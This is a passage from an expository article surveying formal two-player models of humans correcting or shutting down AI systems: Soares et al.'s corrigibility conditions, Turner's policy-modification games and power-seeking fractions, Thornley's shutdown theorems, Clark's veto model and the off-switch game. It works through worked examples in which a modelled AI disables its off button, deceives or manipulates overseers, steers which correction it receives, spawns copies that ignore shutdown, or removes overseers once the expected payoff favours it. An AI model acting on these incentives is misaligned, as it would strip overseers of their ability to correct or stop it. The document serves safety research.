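# Two-Player Models of Human Correction of AI Systems: Manipulation, Resistance and the Timing of Intervention

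## What a correction game contains

A correction game is a formal two-player model in which a human can correct an AI and the AI can affect whether that happens. A correction is a human act that changes what the AI will do from then on, and shutdown is the special case in which the AI stops. AI safety researchers began writing such models in the mid-2010s to examine an argument previously made mostly in prose. The argument is that an AI will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, by staying switched on, so it may have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

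The concern has since appeared in practical guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "interruptibility" among its principles for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The principle is that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

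### The vocabulary, with a robot and a button

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Suppose a robot is sorting ten parcels while a person sits beside an off button.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means how many parcels remain, whether the robot is running and whether the button still works. An action is something a player can do in a state, such as sorting a parcel, tampering with the button or, for the person, pressing it. A policy is a rule that gives a player's action in every state, such as "sort while parcels remain, then wait". The reward function assigns numbers to states, or to actions in states, and the modelled AI acts to maximise their expected total. This robot gets 1 for each parcel, so a full run is worth 10.

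A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, the first parcel counts 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81, and the run of ten about 6.5. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the factor keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, and it can also represent a constant chance that the interaction ends at the next step (10 per cent for a factor of 0.9). The horizon is the number of steps over which the AI adds up its rewards, here ten. A robot that somebody has switched off for good is in a terminal state, in which nothing further happens and no more reward comes.

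Correction games draw on two traditions that use the word "model" differently. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that reinforcement learning researchers use it to mean a probability law for the next state plus a reward function, while economists use it to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept (roughly, an account of how the players' choices fit together). A correction game needs the first kind of model for the room and the robot, and much of the second once the person's choices depend on what she wants and believes.

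### Three steps

In the smallest useful correction game, the AI acts, the human either presses the button or doesn't, and the AI responds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) used this form and introduced the notion of a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it and does not manipulate them. The AI in the paper picks a first action from a finite set, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and picks a second action. Problems arise because the first action can change the probability of a press. To solve the game, one works backwards, first finding the AI's best second action after every combination of first action and observation, then picking the first action with the highest expected value given those later choices.

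To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down. The person presses the button with probability 0.3. Before she decides, the robot can disable the button, which reduces its reward by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9 whatever she does. So a robot that maximises expected reward disables the button. Its reward function has no term for survival, but disabling the button takes away only 1 and avoids an expected loss of 3 (0.3 × 10).

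Small changes to the set-up can turn the answer round:

| Change to the example | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 |
| Disabling costs 4 | 7 | 6 |
| The person presses with probability 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Three parcels instead of ten | 2.1 | 2 |
| Discount factor of 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.24 |
| A press is only a request, which the robot can ignore | 10 | 9 |

The last row is the worst case in the table, even though the robot leaves the button alone. It has no reason to tamper with the button, because it ignores the request at the third step and carries on sorting. Anyone who counted only acts of tampering would score this robot as safe.

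Carey and Everitt (2023) guard against that mistake in *Human Control* by using separate variables for the human's request, the AI's decision whether to obey, and whether the system actually shuts down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It can shape the conversation so that the request never comes, or it can receive the request and open a new chat window instead of stopping. The separate variables also cover an AI that obeys but fails to stop because it earlier set up other programs that do not respond to shutdown, and a human who shuts the system down without waiting for the AI's decision.

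The button example closely resembles the off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents. An agent walks across a grid to a goal and may be interrupted on the way, but stepping on a certain tile disables the interruption mechanism. In a version described in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the chance of interruption is 50 per cent, and the agent receives a reward of 42 for an uninterrupted 8-step walk or 38 for a 12-step detour that disables the interruption first. If an interrupted walk counts as 0, the direct route averages 21, so the incentive to tamper is far larger than the parcel robot's.

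The person in the parcel room is barely a player yet, because she presses with probability 0.3 whether the robot is sorting well or crushing the boxes. Her press therefore carries no information about the robot's work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the press depend on what the AI's action is worth to her, and its more hopeful result depends on that change.

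### What the 2015 paper asked of a corrigible AI

Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave their requirements twice, once in words and once for the three-step model. In words, a corrigible AI must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage;
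4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The formal list sets five conditions on the AI's utility function, the counterpart of a reward function for whole courses of events. It must give the AI an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause it to be pressed. It must favour building further AIs only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the AI should pursue its ordinary task. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

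Manipulation needs a ban separate from the first requirement, which covers resistance, because an AI that cannot disable its button may still gain by misleading the person who presses it. Suppose engineers bolt down the parcel robot's button so that the robot can't disable it. The robot can still talk. Giving the person a misleading account of its work reduces its reward by 0.5 and lowers the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.1. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5, against 7 for saying nothing, so it now has an incentive to mislead the person instead of disabling the button. Soares and colleagues expected a similar problem with penalties for deception. The AI would still gain by changing the programmers' minds, and would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of "deception" misses. They wanted an AI that never has this incentive, which is a much stronger requirement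 than blocking the known ways of acting on it.

The ban is narrower in the formal list, where "Do not manipulate or deceive" became "have no incentive to prevent or cause a press". This leaves out lies about anything else. Carey and Everitt find a similar gap in their own definition, which would allow an AI to do something as beneficial as curing cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. They also point out that the word "attempt" makes the 2015 ban depend on the AI's intentions. Their definition refers only to behaviour and its consequences, which an outsider can test without access to the AI's internals.

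Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the condition against causing a press, because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. The 2015 paper considers a different case, an AI that values shutdown so highly that it deliberately does harm to get its programmers to press. Each position seems right about its own case, but a condition on the probability of a press does not distinguish warnings from threats.

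An AI can meet every condition on the list and still be useless or even harmful. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent in a one-round game. Some policies meet the conditions that apply in one round but leave the human worse off in expectation, while others benefit her but violate those conditions. A parcel robot of the first kind always stops on command but ruins every parcel while the person is asleep.

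### Shutdown and correction in general

Soares and colleagues called shutdown "a brute form of correction". An off button lets a person either keep the robot as it is or stop it, but usually she wants to change what it does, for example to make it sort by postcode instead of size. To do that she needs to change the robot's policy, and shutdown amounts to replacing that policy with one that does nothing. Alex Turner starts from the general case of policy change in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. In his game both players act, the state changes, and a fixed rule, the policy modification function, determines from the state and their actions which policy each player will follow next. He does not assume that either player maximises anything.

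The same arithmetic applies if a press switches the robot to sorting by postcode instead of stopping it. Suppose the robot's current reward function scores this new behaviour at 4. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Disabling it still gives 9, so the robot still disables it, though it gains less by doing so. Once the new behaviour scores above about 6.7, the robot does better by leaving the button alone. Above 10, it gains by getting the person to press. Soares and colleagues prove the general result for shutdown: if shutdown is worth too little, the AI will give up some reward to prevent a press, and if it is worth too much, the AI will do so to cause one. The indifference method, which adjusts the reward until the AI values the futures with and without a press equally, starts from this observation.

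Much of the literature nevertheless models only shutdown, and Carey and Everitt defend this restriction. They argue that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections, and that a single request can serve as a snapshot of a longer interaction in which the AI could stop at every moment. This is reasonable for studying resistance, but shutdown covers only part of what operators want. An off button cannot redirect a task halfway through or undo what the agent has already done, and the Singapore principle includes both kinds of correction. In *The Oversight Game*, a human who chooses to oversee can trigger a correction without ending the run.

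### What a model this small can establish

A correction game can refute a general claim by providing a single counterexample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. The parcel robot is a counterexample to that view.

A model can also show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised the robot's choice by letting an agent leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance of a press or raise it. He proved from six assumptions that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects with a press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he adds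 an initial step in which a human asks the AI to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an AI that gives weight to human wishes will not be indifferent between complying and defying. He argues that predicting a catastrophe from the theorem also requires showing that real systems will be badly wrong about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it. That seems correct, and further work within Thornley's model could not supply this premise.

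A correction game also cannot show how often anything happens. The 9 and the 7 don't measure the share of deployed systems that would tamper with their controls, or show whether those systems maximise a fixed reward at all. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, a paper on toy models in science, separates models embedded in an empirically confirmed theory, which lends them support, from autonomous models such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, which have no such theory behind them. Correction games are autonomous, because there is no confirmed general theory of how advanced AI systems choose. According to the 2015 paper, literal shutdown buttons are not expected to be attached to real agents, and the eventual framework for corrigible reasoning will quite likely look nothing like the paper's own.

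### The choices a modeller has to make

Because the result depends so heavily on the assumptions, building a correction game is mostly a matter of choosing them. The choices come in roughly this order, since later ones depend on earlier ones:

1. The rules: who moves when, what each move does to the state, and whether a press stops the robot or only asks it to stop.
2. The AI's goal: a fixed reward function, like the robot's, or the human's own preferences, of which the AI is unsure.
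3. What each side knows and can communicate. The person may not see that the button is dead, and the robot may have noticed damage that she has missed.
4. How the AI's influence on the human works, and in particular whether she can disregard what it tells her.
5. When a correction can take effect: once before the sorting starts, between any two parcels, or only after something has gone wrong.
6. How to measure the correction that remains possible. A working button is one measure, and the range of policies the person could still install is another.
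7. Which objective, if any, makes the AI accept correction without also making it seek correction or stop doing its job.
8. How to check the result against simulations and against systems that people actually run.

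## Writing the rules, and solving them for an AI with a fixed goal

The rules of a correction game must specify how every combination of moves affects the world and the players' policies. In the parcel robot's game, a single press determined both by stopping the robot for good. Alex Turner's game specifies the two effects separately, so a modeller can describe a correction that leaves the AI running under a different policy, or an AI action that changes the human but leaves the room as it was.

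### Turner's game

The game has four components:

- S, the set of states.
- A, the set of actions.
- T, the transition function. It takes the current state and both players' actions and returns a probability for each possible next state.
- f, the policy modification function. It takes a player's current policy, the current state and both players' actions, and returns the policy that player will follow on the next turn.

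A policy here assigns an action to each state, regardless of the turn number, so with three actions and four states there are 3⁴ = 81 policies. The human chooses from a smaller set, the policies she could think of.

Each turn has three stages:

1. The human and the AI act at the same moment, each as their current policy directs.
2. T gives the next state, with an element of chance if the modeller wants one.
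3. f gives the AI's next policy and the human's next policy.

T and f are part of the environment, and neither player controls them. Turner calls f a "bridging law" because it turns actions in the world into policy changes. A modeller can make the players take turns by defining T so that its output doesn't depend on the human's action in some states, or on the AI's in others.

Neither player has a payoff. In most of game theory, the analyst starts from payoffs and works out the policies, but here the policies are inputs, so one can run the game with any pair of them, even if the human's policy is to type nonsense. Turner wanted this freedom because he was trying to measure how far a given AI policy leaves itself open to change (policy-modification corrigibility). Without payoffs, though, one can't predict what an AI will do from the game alone.

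### The painted room

Turner's example is a room whose walls start blue. The state is the wall colour (blue or red) and whether a correction terminal is on. The human can *attempt* a colour, *determine* a colour, or go to the terminal and enter any policy for the AI. The AI can do nothing, toggle the terminal, *persuade* towards a colour, *manipulate* towards a colour with x per cent strength, or *force* a colour. Only the AI's action counts on the first turn, and after that the outcome depends on both players.

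Here is what happens from the second turn on, if the terminal is on, the human wants blue and the AI pushes for red:

| AI's action | Human attempts blue | Human determines blue | Human enters a new AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blue | Blue | AI follows the new policy next turn |
| Toggle the terminal | Blue | Blue | AI follows the new policy next turn, with the terminal off |
| Persuade red | Red | Blue | AI follows the new policy next turn |
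| Manipulate red at 70% | 70% red, 30% blue | 70% red, 30% blue | 70%: red, and the AI keeps its old policy; 30%: the new policy takes over |
| Force red | Red | Red | Red, and the AI keeps its old policy |

(Turner's wording leaves it slightly open whether manipulation blocks reprogramming every time or only when it succeeds. The table assumes the latter.)

Persuasion can defeat an attempt but not a determination, so the human always has a policy that persuasion cannot change. No human policy can withstand manipulation or force. Turner writes this override directly into the rules, though he notes that a real AI would achieve it by exploiting how people make decisions, for instance with biased information.

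A toggle takes effect on the following turn, and this timing determines whether the human can correct the AI at all. Suppose the AI toggles the terminal on turn 1. The human's action on that turn has no effect, and the terminal is off from turn 2 on, so whenever she enters a new policy, f returns the old one. The AI keeps its starting policy for the whole game unless that policy turns the terminal back on.

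Now suppose the AI does nothing on turn 1 and toggles the terminal on turn 2, while the human is entering a new policy. The terminal still works during turn 2, so f installs her policy. The AI follows it from turn 3, but the terminal is now off and she can't correct the AI again. Turner's analysis stops there, but the rules seem to let the human get the terminal back. A policy covers every state, including those with the terminal off, so the one she enters on turn 2 can include the line "if the terminal is off, toggle it". The AI then toggles it on turn 3, and it works again on turn 4. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible AI to repair broken safety measures. The human can get that behaviour here by including the instruction in her turn 2 policy, but if she leaves it out, she can't add it later.

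Anyone programming the game will need to tidy the definitions in a few places. Turner writes a single f for both players. Taken literally, that would also give the human the policy typed into the terminal, so the program needs one function per player. The players also need separate action sets, because a shared set could never be large enough to hold one action for every policy built from it. With one strength of manipulation per colour, the AI has eight actions and therefore 8⁴ = 4,096 policies over the four combinations of colour and terminal, and the human needs a terminal action for each. Since f returns one definite policy, it can't represent a 70 per cent probability that a correction fails, so either f must return probabilities or the state must record the result of the draw. The state also needs a marker for the special first turn, because T does not take the turn number as an input.

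### Giving the AI a reward

Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for every turn from 2 to 10 on which the walls are red, and the human determines blue every time. Forcing red earns 9, manipulation with a 70 per cent chance of success earns 6.3 on average, and persuasion earns 0. Persuasion also earns 9 if the human only attempts blue. But force also blocks reprogramming, so it earns 9 whatever the human's policy is.

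Turner concludes that almost every reward function over states has an optimal policy that forces one colour or the other. This result depends largely on the assumption that force in this room always works and carries no penalty. If each use of force carried a penalty of 0.4, manipulation that works 70 per cent of the time would earn more on average (0.7 a turn, against 0.6 for force).

Turner also has to choose how to score an AI whose policy may change partway through. He scores only starting policies and credits each one with all the reward that follows from it, including reward that arrives after f has replaced that policy. The AI therefore judges its own correction by the reward function it had before the correction.

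That rule largely determines the outcome in a smaller environment, which Turner analysed in *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* (2021). There are three positions in a row, A, B and C, and the AI starts at B. An episode lasts ten steps, and the reward depends only on the final state. The AI can go left, go right, do nothing or disable the correction mechanism. If it disables the mechanism on its first move, it can then move freely and finish at any position. After any other first move, the human replaces its policy with one that heads for A, so the episode always ends there.

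The human's behaviour is fixed, so only the AI has a decision to make, and it chooses by comparing the scores of four possible endings. Accepting correction leads to "A, corrected". Disabling leads to "A, uncorrected", "B, uncorrected" or "C, uncorrected", whichever scores highest. Accepting is strictly best only if "A, corrected" scores higher than each of the other three.

Four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, each a permutation of the same reward function. Accepting is strictly best only in the 6 permutations that assign 10 to "A, corrected", a quarter of the total. If two endings tie for the top reward, as with 10, 10, 4 and 1, accepting is never strictly best, because at least one 10 is always on the disabling side. So for any reward function, accepting is strictly best in at most 1/4 of the permutations.

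The argument generalises to n positions by swapping scores. In any permutation where accepting is strictly best, exchanging the top score with that of one of the uncorrected endings makes disabling strictly best. There are n such exchanges, and each gives a different permutation, so the permutations that favour disabling outnumber those that favour accepting by at least n to 1. Accepting is therefore strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of them, which is 1 in 11 with ten positions and about 1 per cent with a hundred. The episode has to be long enough for the AI to reach every position. Turner proved the general form as a scaling law in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If one set of policies allows n times as many outcomes as another, the first set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations of every reward function.

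The result changes if the reward depends only on the position and not on whether the AI was corrected. "A, corrected" and "A, uncorrected" then score the same, so there are only three scores to permute. Accepting correction is optimal only when A has the top score. If the three scores are different, that happens in 2 of the 6 permutations, or 1/3, and for n positions the fraction is 1/n. Even then, accepting only ties with disabling, because an AI that disables the mechanism can still go to A. Turner states 1/n as an upper bound for every reward function, but the bound holds only if there is a single best position. If two of the three positions tie for the top score, accepting is optimal in two thirds of the permutations, and if all positions score the same, it is always optimal.

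### What the fractions measure

If an AI would accept correction under a quarter of the permutations, we can infer a 25 per cent chance that it will accept correction only if its designers were equally likely to pick each permutation. When a reader raised this under the scaling-law post, Turner replied that he was making no claim about which variants people are likely to specify.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), the peer-reviewed version of the idea, proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, roughly meaning that they keep options open. Here too, "tend" means "for most reward functions".

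In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner himself listed the conditions for the results. The AI must follow an optimal policy, and the environment must be finite, fully observable and have the right symmetries. The results also ignore how people write reward functions in practice, which matters a good deal for correction. Someone who rewards the parcel robot per parcel can't assign a separate reward to "ten parcels sorted, never corrected", so many of the permutations in the count correspond to reward functions she could not have written.

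In May 2023 Turner added a note to both posts calling them correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think that they misdescribe the role of reward. In his view, reward mostly supplies the signal for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It does not become the network's goal, and the trained policy is not optimal for it. If he is right, the mathematics of the ten-step environment is sound but describes a kind of agent that training does not produce.

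The follow-up he recommended, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing a decision-maker's parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Maximisers and rules that choose at random meet this condition, but a rule that picks the same option whatever its parameters does not. The result covers far more agents, but Clark points out in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that "tends to" still describes a range of possible objectives and not any particular AI.

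So the fractions are best read as a warning to modellers. An AI in a correction game will usually resist if it has an arbitrary fixed reward and many states it can reach, so finding resistance in such a game is not a discovery about AI systems.

### Accepting one correction, and accepting all of them

The ten-step environment also has two grades of corrigibility. An AI is *weakly corrigible* to a given new policy if at least one of its optimal policies does not begin by disabling the correction mechanism. It is *strictly corrigible* if none of them does. An AI that is only weakly corrigible may still disable the mechanism, because the optimal policies that begin this way earn it the same reward as those that don't.

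Operators want an AI that is strictly corrigible to any policy they might install. Suppose the human may send the AI to A, B or C, and write R(A), R(B) and R(C) for the AI's rewards for finishing there, whether or not the human corrects it. Strict corrigibility to the policy that heads for C requires R(C) to be greater than the largest of R(A), R(B) and R(C). Since R(C) is one of the three, it would have to be greater than itself, so the requirement cannot be met even for one correction.

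Weak corrigibility to the C policy only requires R(C) to be at least as large as R(A) and R(B). Weak corrigibility to all three policies requires each reward to be at least as large as the others, so all three must be equal. An AI with that reward function accepts any correction, but is indifferent to everything it could do in the environment, including disabling the mechanism.

The obvious repair, making the reward depend on whether the human has corrected the AI, can make the AI accept correction but can also make it seek correction out. If the three corrected endings are worth 8, 9 and 10 and the three uncorrected ones 1, 2 and 3, every correction beats every alternative, and the AI is strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But if the rules change so that the human leaves the AI alone by default and the AI can manipulate her into correcting it, the same reward function gives it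 a reason to do so, because it gets at least 8 by manipulating her and at most 3 by doing nothing.

Turner explains this through the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the "VNM" of the title, which links consistent preferences between gambles to maximising an expected value. A reward function over final states ranks those states, and the ranking stays the same when the rules change. Operators want an AI that lets itself be corrected if they are going to correct it, and that doesn't try to bring about correction if they aren't. No single ranking of final states makes an AI strictly prefer both behaviours.

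A reader's comment under the post uses the example of a hallway to reach a similar conclusion. The AI should go to the right-hand end when a switch is set to R and to the left-hand end when it is set to L. If a person flips the switch, changes her mind and flips it back, the AI will pass the same spot several times. An AI that always moved to states it scores higher could not return to a spot it had left for a better one.

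Turner added that if an AI is strictly corrigible to the policy that heads for A, then A was already its favourite ending, and it would have headed there without being corrected. The AI in this model therefore accepts correction only when it makes no difference, whereas people want to be able to correct an AI because they may change their minds about what it should do.

How far the impossibility extends is less clear. Turner claimed it only for this environment. Rewarding the combination of final state and last action does not help, by his account, but he left open what happens when reward accumulates over all ten steps. That would at least allow a penalty for the act of disabling, which he dismissed as a hacky prohibition. One reader replied that such prohibitions may be exactly what is needed, because corrigibility concerns the methods an AI uses and not the state it ends up in. The reader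 seems to have the better of this exchange as far as the theorem goes. A penalty on an action lies outside the theorem's assumptions, and it works in an environment with only one way to disable the mechanism. It gets harder when there are many ways and nobody has a list. (Turner's own partial remedy, attainable utility preservation, uses a reward that changes with the rules of the environment.)

### Steering the correction

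All of this assumes that the human's choice of correction does not depend on what the AI does, which Turner considered the most important of his simplifying assumptions. If the choice does depend on the AI's behavior, the AI may have a reason to accept correction, though not a reassuring one.

Suppose the AI scores 2 for finishing at A, 5 at B and 9 at C, whether or not the human corrects it. If her correction always sends it to A, it scores 2 by accepting the correction and 9 by disabling the correction mechanism, so it disables the mechanism. Now suppose she sees its first move before choosing the correction. She installs the A policy if it goes left, the B policy if it does nothing and the C policy if it goes right. The AI goes right, accepts the correction to C and scores 9 without disabling the mechanism. Its first move now determines its new policy, so the human no longer decides anything,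 but someone who checked only for disabling would record an improvement.

The AI may prefer steering even if it doesn't always work. Suppose disabling reduces the AI's payoff by 1, to 8. If the AI goes right, it gets the C policy with probability q and the A policy otherwise, so its average payoff is 9q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 7q. It therefore prefers to steer when q exceeds 6/7, or about 86 per cent, and to disable when q is lower.

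In the counting argument, too, accepting is best more often when more corrections are possible. If accepting can lead to k different endings and disabling to n, and all have different rewards, the highest reward is on the accepting side in k/(n + k) of the permutations. With three positions, that is a quarter for one correction, as found earlier, and a half for three. If the reward does not depend on correction status, an AI that can choose among all three corrections never has to disable anything, because it can always get itself corrected to its favourite position.

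Turner concludes that greater variety in the possible corrections weakens the incentive to avoid correction but strengthens the incentive to influence which correction arrives. A modeller who makes the human more responsive, which is usually considered more realistic, should therefore expect less open resistance and more manipulation, and should check that the model can capture that manipulation.

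### Agents that care about the button

Turner counts reward functions, while Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button concern a single agent's preferences. That agent need not have a reward function. It has preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of possible courses of events, each with the probability the agent assigns to it.

In his First Theorem the agent can *Leave* the button alone, try to *Prevent* a press or try to *Cause* one. Suppose the probability of a press is 0.3 after Leave, 0.1 after Prevent and 0.6 after Cause. The actions change these probabilities and nothing else about what follows. The theorem's six conditions are:

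- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's ranking of two lotteries does not depend on what other lotteries are available.
- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action and outcome, and uses those predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to tamper.
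- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between things the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity*: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better Chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to shift probability from Y to X.

To outline the proof, suppose the agent prefers running on to being shut down. Prevent gives it a 0.9 chance of running on, Leave 0.7 and Cause 0.4. By Backward Induction, the agent treats its actions as these three lotteries. It is indifferent to the tampering itself, so only the chances matter to it, and by Better Chances it picks Prevent. If it prefers shutdown, the same steps lead to Cause. The strength of the preference doesn't matter, because the agent gives up nothing by tampering in Thornley's set-up (his Third Theorem covers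 agents that would have to give something up).

An agent is safe from both results if it has no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that this is hard to arrange in a useful agent. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds *Completeness*, which says that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. So if the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then for any third lottery Z, it prefers Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X, and it prefers Y to Z whenever it prefers X to Z.

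In Thornley's example, an agent runs for a short or long time and discovers between 0 and 5 facts. Among runs of equal length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each possible short run with each possible long run gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must also prefer the long run with 3 to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore be ranked equal to at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs and must have one in at least 30. If it could discover up to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs, and it could lack a preference in at most 101 of them, about 1 per cent.

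In each remaining pair, the agent would gain by moving probability towards the run it prefers, and tampering with the button is often a way to do that. The qualification "often" is Thornley's, and it is needed because the Second Theorem does not mention a button. A preference between two runs gives the agent a reason to tamper only if those runs are what it expects with and without a press.

Thornley presents the theorems as a way to search for solutions, because an agent that is certain not to tamper must violate at least one of their conditions. He finds no condition that a useful agent could clearly violate while remaining easy to shut down. The natural one to try is indifference to tampering, since one could train the agent to dislike tampering. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training, and Thornley lists others it could still use, including misleading arguments,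 promises, threats, a decoy button, and copies of itself that do not respond to the real button. The dislike might also be too weak when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to tamper. Turner's hacky prohibition faces a similar difficulty. Completeness seems to him a more promising condition to violate. If the agent can regard two runs as neither equal nor one better than the other, adding one fact to the long run need not produce a preference, and the counting argument above fails.

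### Human override as a cost

Clark expresses the same incentive as a formula and then asks what an AI would do about it. A veto here is the power to modify or stop an AI. Let X* be how far the AI would achieve its goal if nobody used the veto, v the probability that somebody uses it, and L the average loss when that happens. The AI's expected achievement is then X* − vL. For the parcel robot, X* is 10, v is 0.3 and L is 10, so the discount vL is 3 and the expected achievement is 7. The robot would gain 1.5 from anything that halved v. Clark holds that this incentive applies to any goal that requires the AI to keep operating and does not inherently require that people exist and do well.

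The AI must also hold its goal as *settled*, which Clark defines to mean that it places no value on an override, either as evidence about what it should be doing or as a way to catch its own mistakes. The second condition matters because an AI can be certain of its goal and still pursue it badly. For example, a parcel robot might have no doubts about its goal but misplace four parcels in ten unless somebody steps in. Left alone, it scores 6. If a person intervenes with probability 0.3 and fixes the fault, the intervention raises the score to 10, so L is −4 and the robot's expected score is 7.2. The robot therefore does better with more human intervention, even though its goal is fixed. A fixed goal leads to resistance only if we also assume that the AI pursues it without errors that people could catch. Turner's ten-step AI satisfies that assumption because it is optimal.

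A positive discount doesn't settle what a settled AI will do. Clark compares four responses: comply, become indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them. Apart from special terms for removal, a response is worth

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is its chance of success, Δ the part of the discount it recovers, c its cost, p the chance that it provokes an intervention, d′ the loss from a provoked intervention and d the ordinary discount. Complying is worth 0 by definition. Let the parcel robot try to influence the person beside the button, with q = 0.5, Δ = 2, c = 0.5, p = 0.2 and d′ = 10. The attempt is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.9, so the robot complies. If the chance of provoking an intervention falls to 0.05, the attempt is worth 0.15 and the robot makes it.

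Removal would also deprive the AI of the electricity, hardware and repairs that people supply. If those inputs are worth more to the AI than the discount, removal leaves it worse off even when it is certain to succeed and uses no resources. Clark adds that this protection weakens as AI systems become able to supply themselves.

The paper's distinctive claim is that an AI whose goal really is human welfare would defeat that goal by destroying humanity, but the goal does not by itself stop the AI from making the veto less likely to be used. Doing so need not harm anyone's welfare as the goal measures it. Manipulating the overseers may count as a harm to them, but Clark stipulates only 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or about 2.5 in a million. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, the harm to the overseers outweighs the gain from capturing them only when that gain is at most about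 2.5 millionths of the goal. A capture that recovered a thousandth of the goal would gain about 400 times that much.

The figure depends on several choices, which Clark acknowledges. The paper stipulates, without evidence, that the most the AI could achieve is equal in size to the whole population's welfare, and it counts only the harm to the manipulated overseers. The result fails on a theory of welfare that counts everyone's loss of control over how they are governed, or that forbids manipulation outright. It also fails if the campaign manipulates a large part of the population, because the harm then grows with the size of the campaign. Weaker assumptions are enough for the qualitative point that a benevolent goal does not protect the override unless the goal includes the override or people's informed control over it.

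Clark calls the basic claim about the discount, with its conditions attached, "nearly analytic". This is fair, since a settled AI is by definition one that counts intervention only as a risk of loss. The paper gives the direction of the incentive but doesn't estimate its size, and Clark says it is contested how many real systems are settled in this sense. The argument also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, and Thornley is looking for a solution among such agents.

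The comparison of responses covers a single round, so it leaves out an AI that spends several rounds making its overseers less watchful and removes them only once detection has become unlikely. Clark knows of no analysis of the repeated version. Turner's game could represent such an AI, because its state carries over from turn to turn and f can make the human a little less ready to use the terminal each time the AI persuades her that all is well.

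## Solving the game when the AI is unsure what the human wants

Turner's ten-step AI takes its reward function as given, so a correction can only move it to an ending that it scores higher or lower. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the AI's goal is instead to maximise the human's utility, which she knows and the AI doesn't. Her decision to press the switch is therefore evidence about the AI's own goal, which can give the AI a reason to leave the switch working.

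### The three moves and the gain from deference

The game concerns a single action that the AI could take. The action is worth U to the human, and both players receive the same payoff. She knows whether U is positive or negative, while the AI has only a probability distribution over its possible values. (Partially observable and signalling versions of the game change what each side knows and can communicate.) The AI moves first and has three options:

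1. *Act* at once, without giving the human a say. The payoff is U.
2. *Switch itself off*. The payoff is 0.
3. *Defer*, which means telling the human what it proposes to do and waiting. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational human lets the AI go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. The AI expects E[max(U, 0)] from this, where E stands for the average over its beliefs. If it decides alone, it has to make the same choice for every possible U, so it expects the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deference is the difference:

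E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

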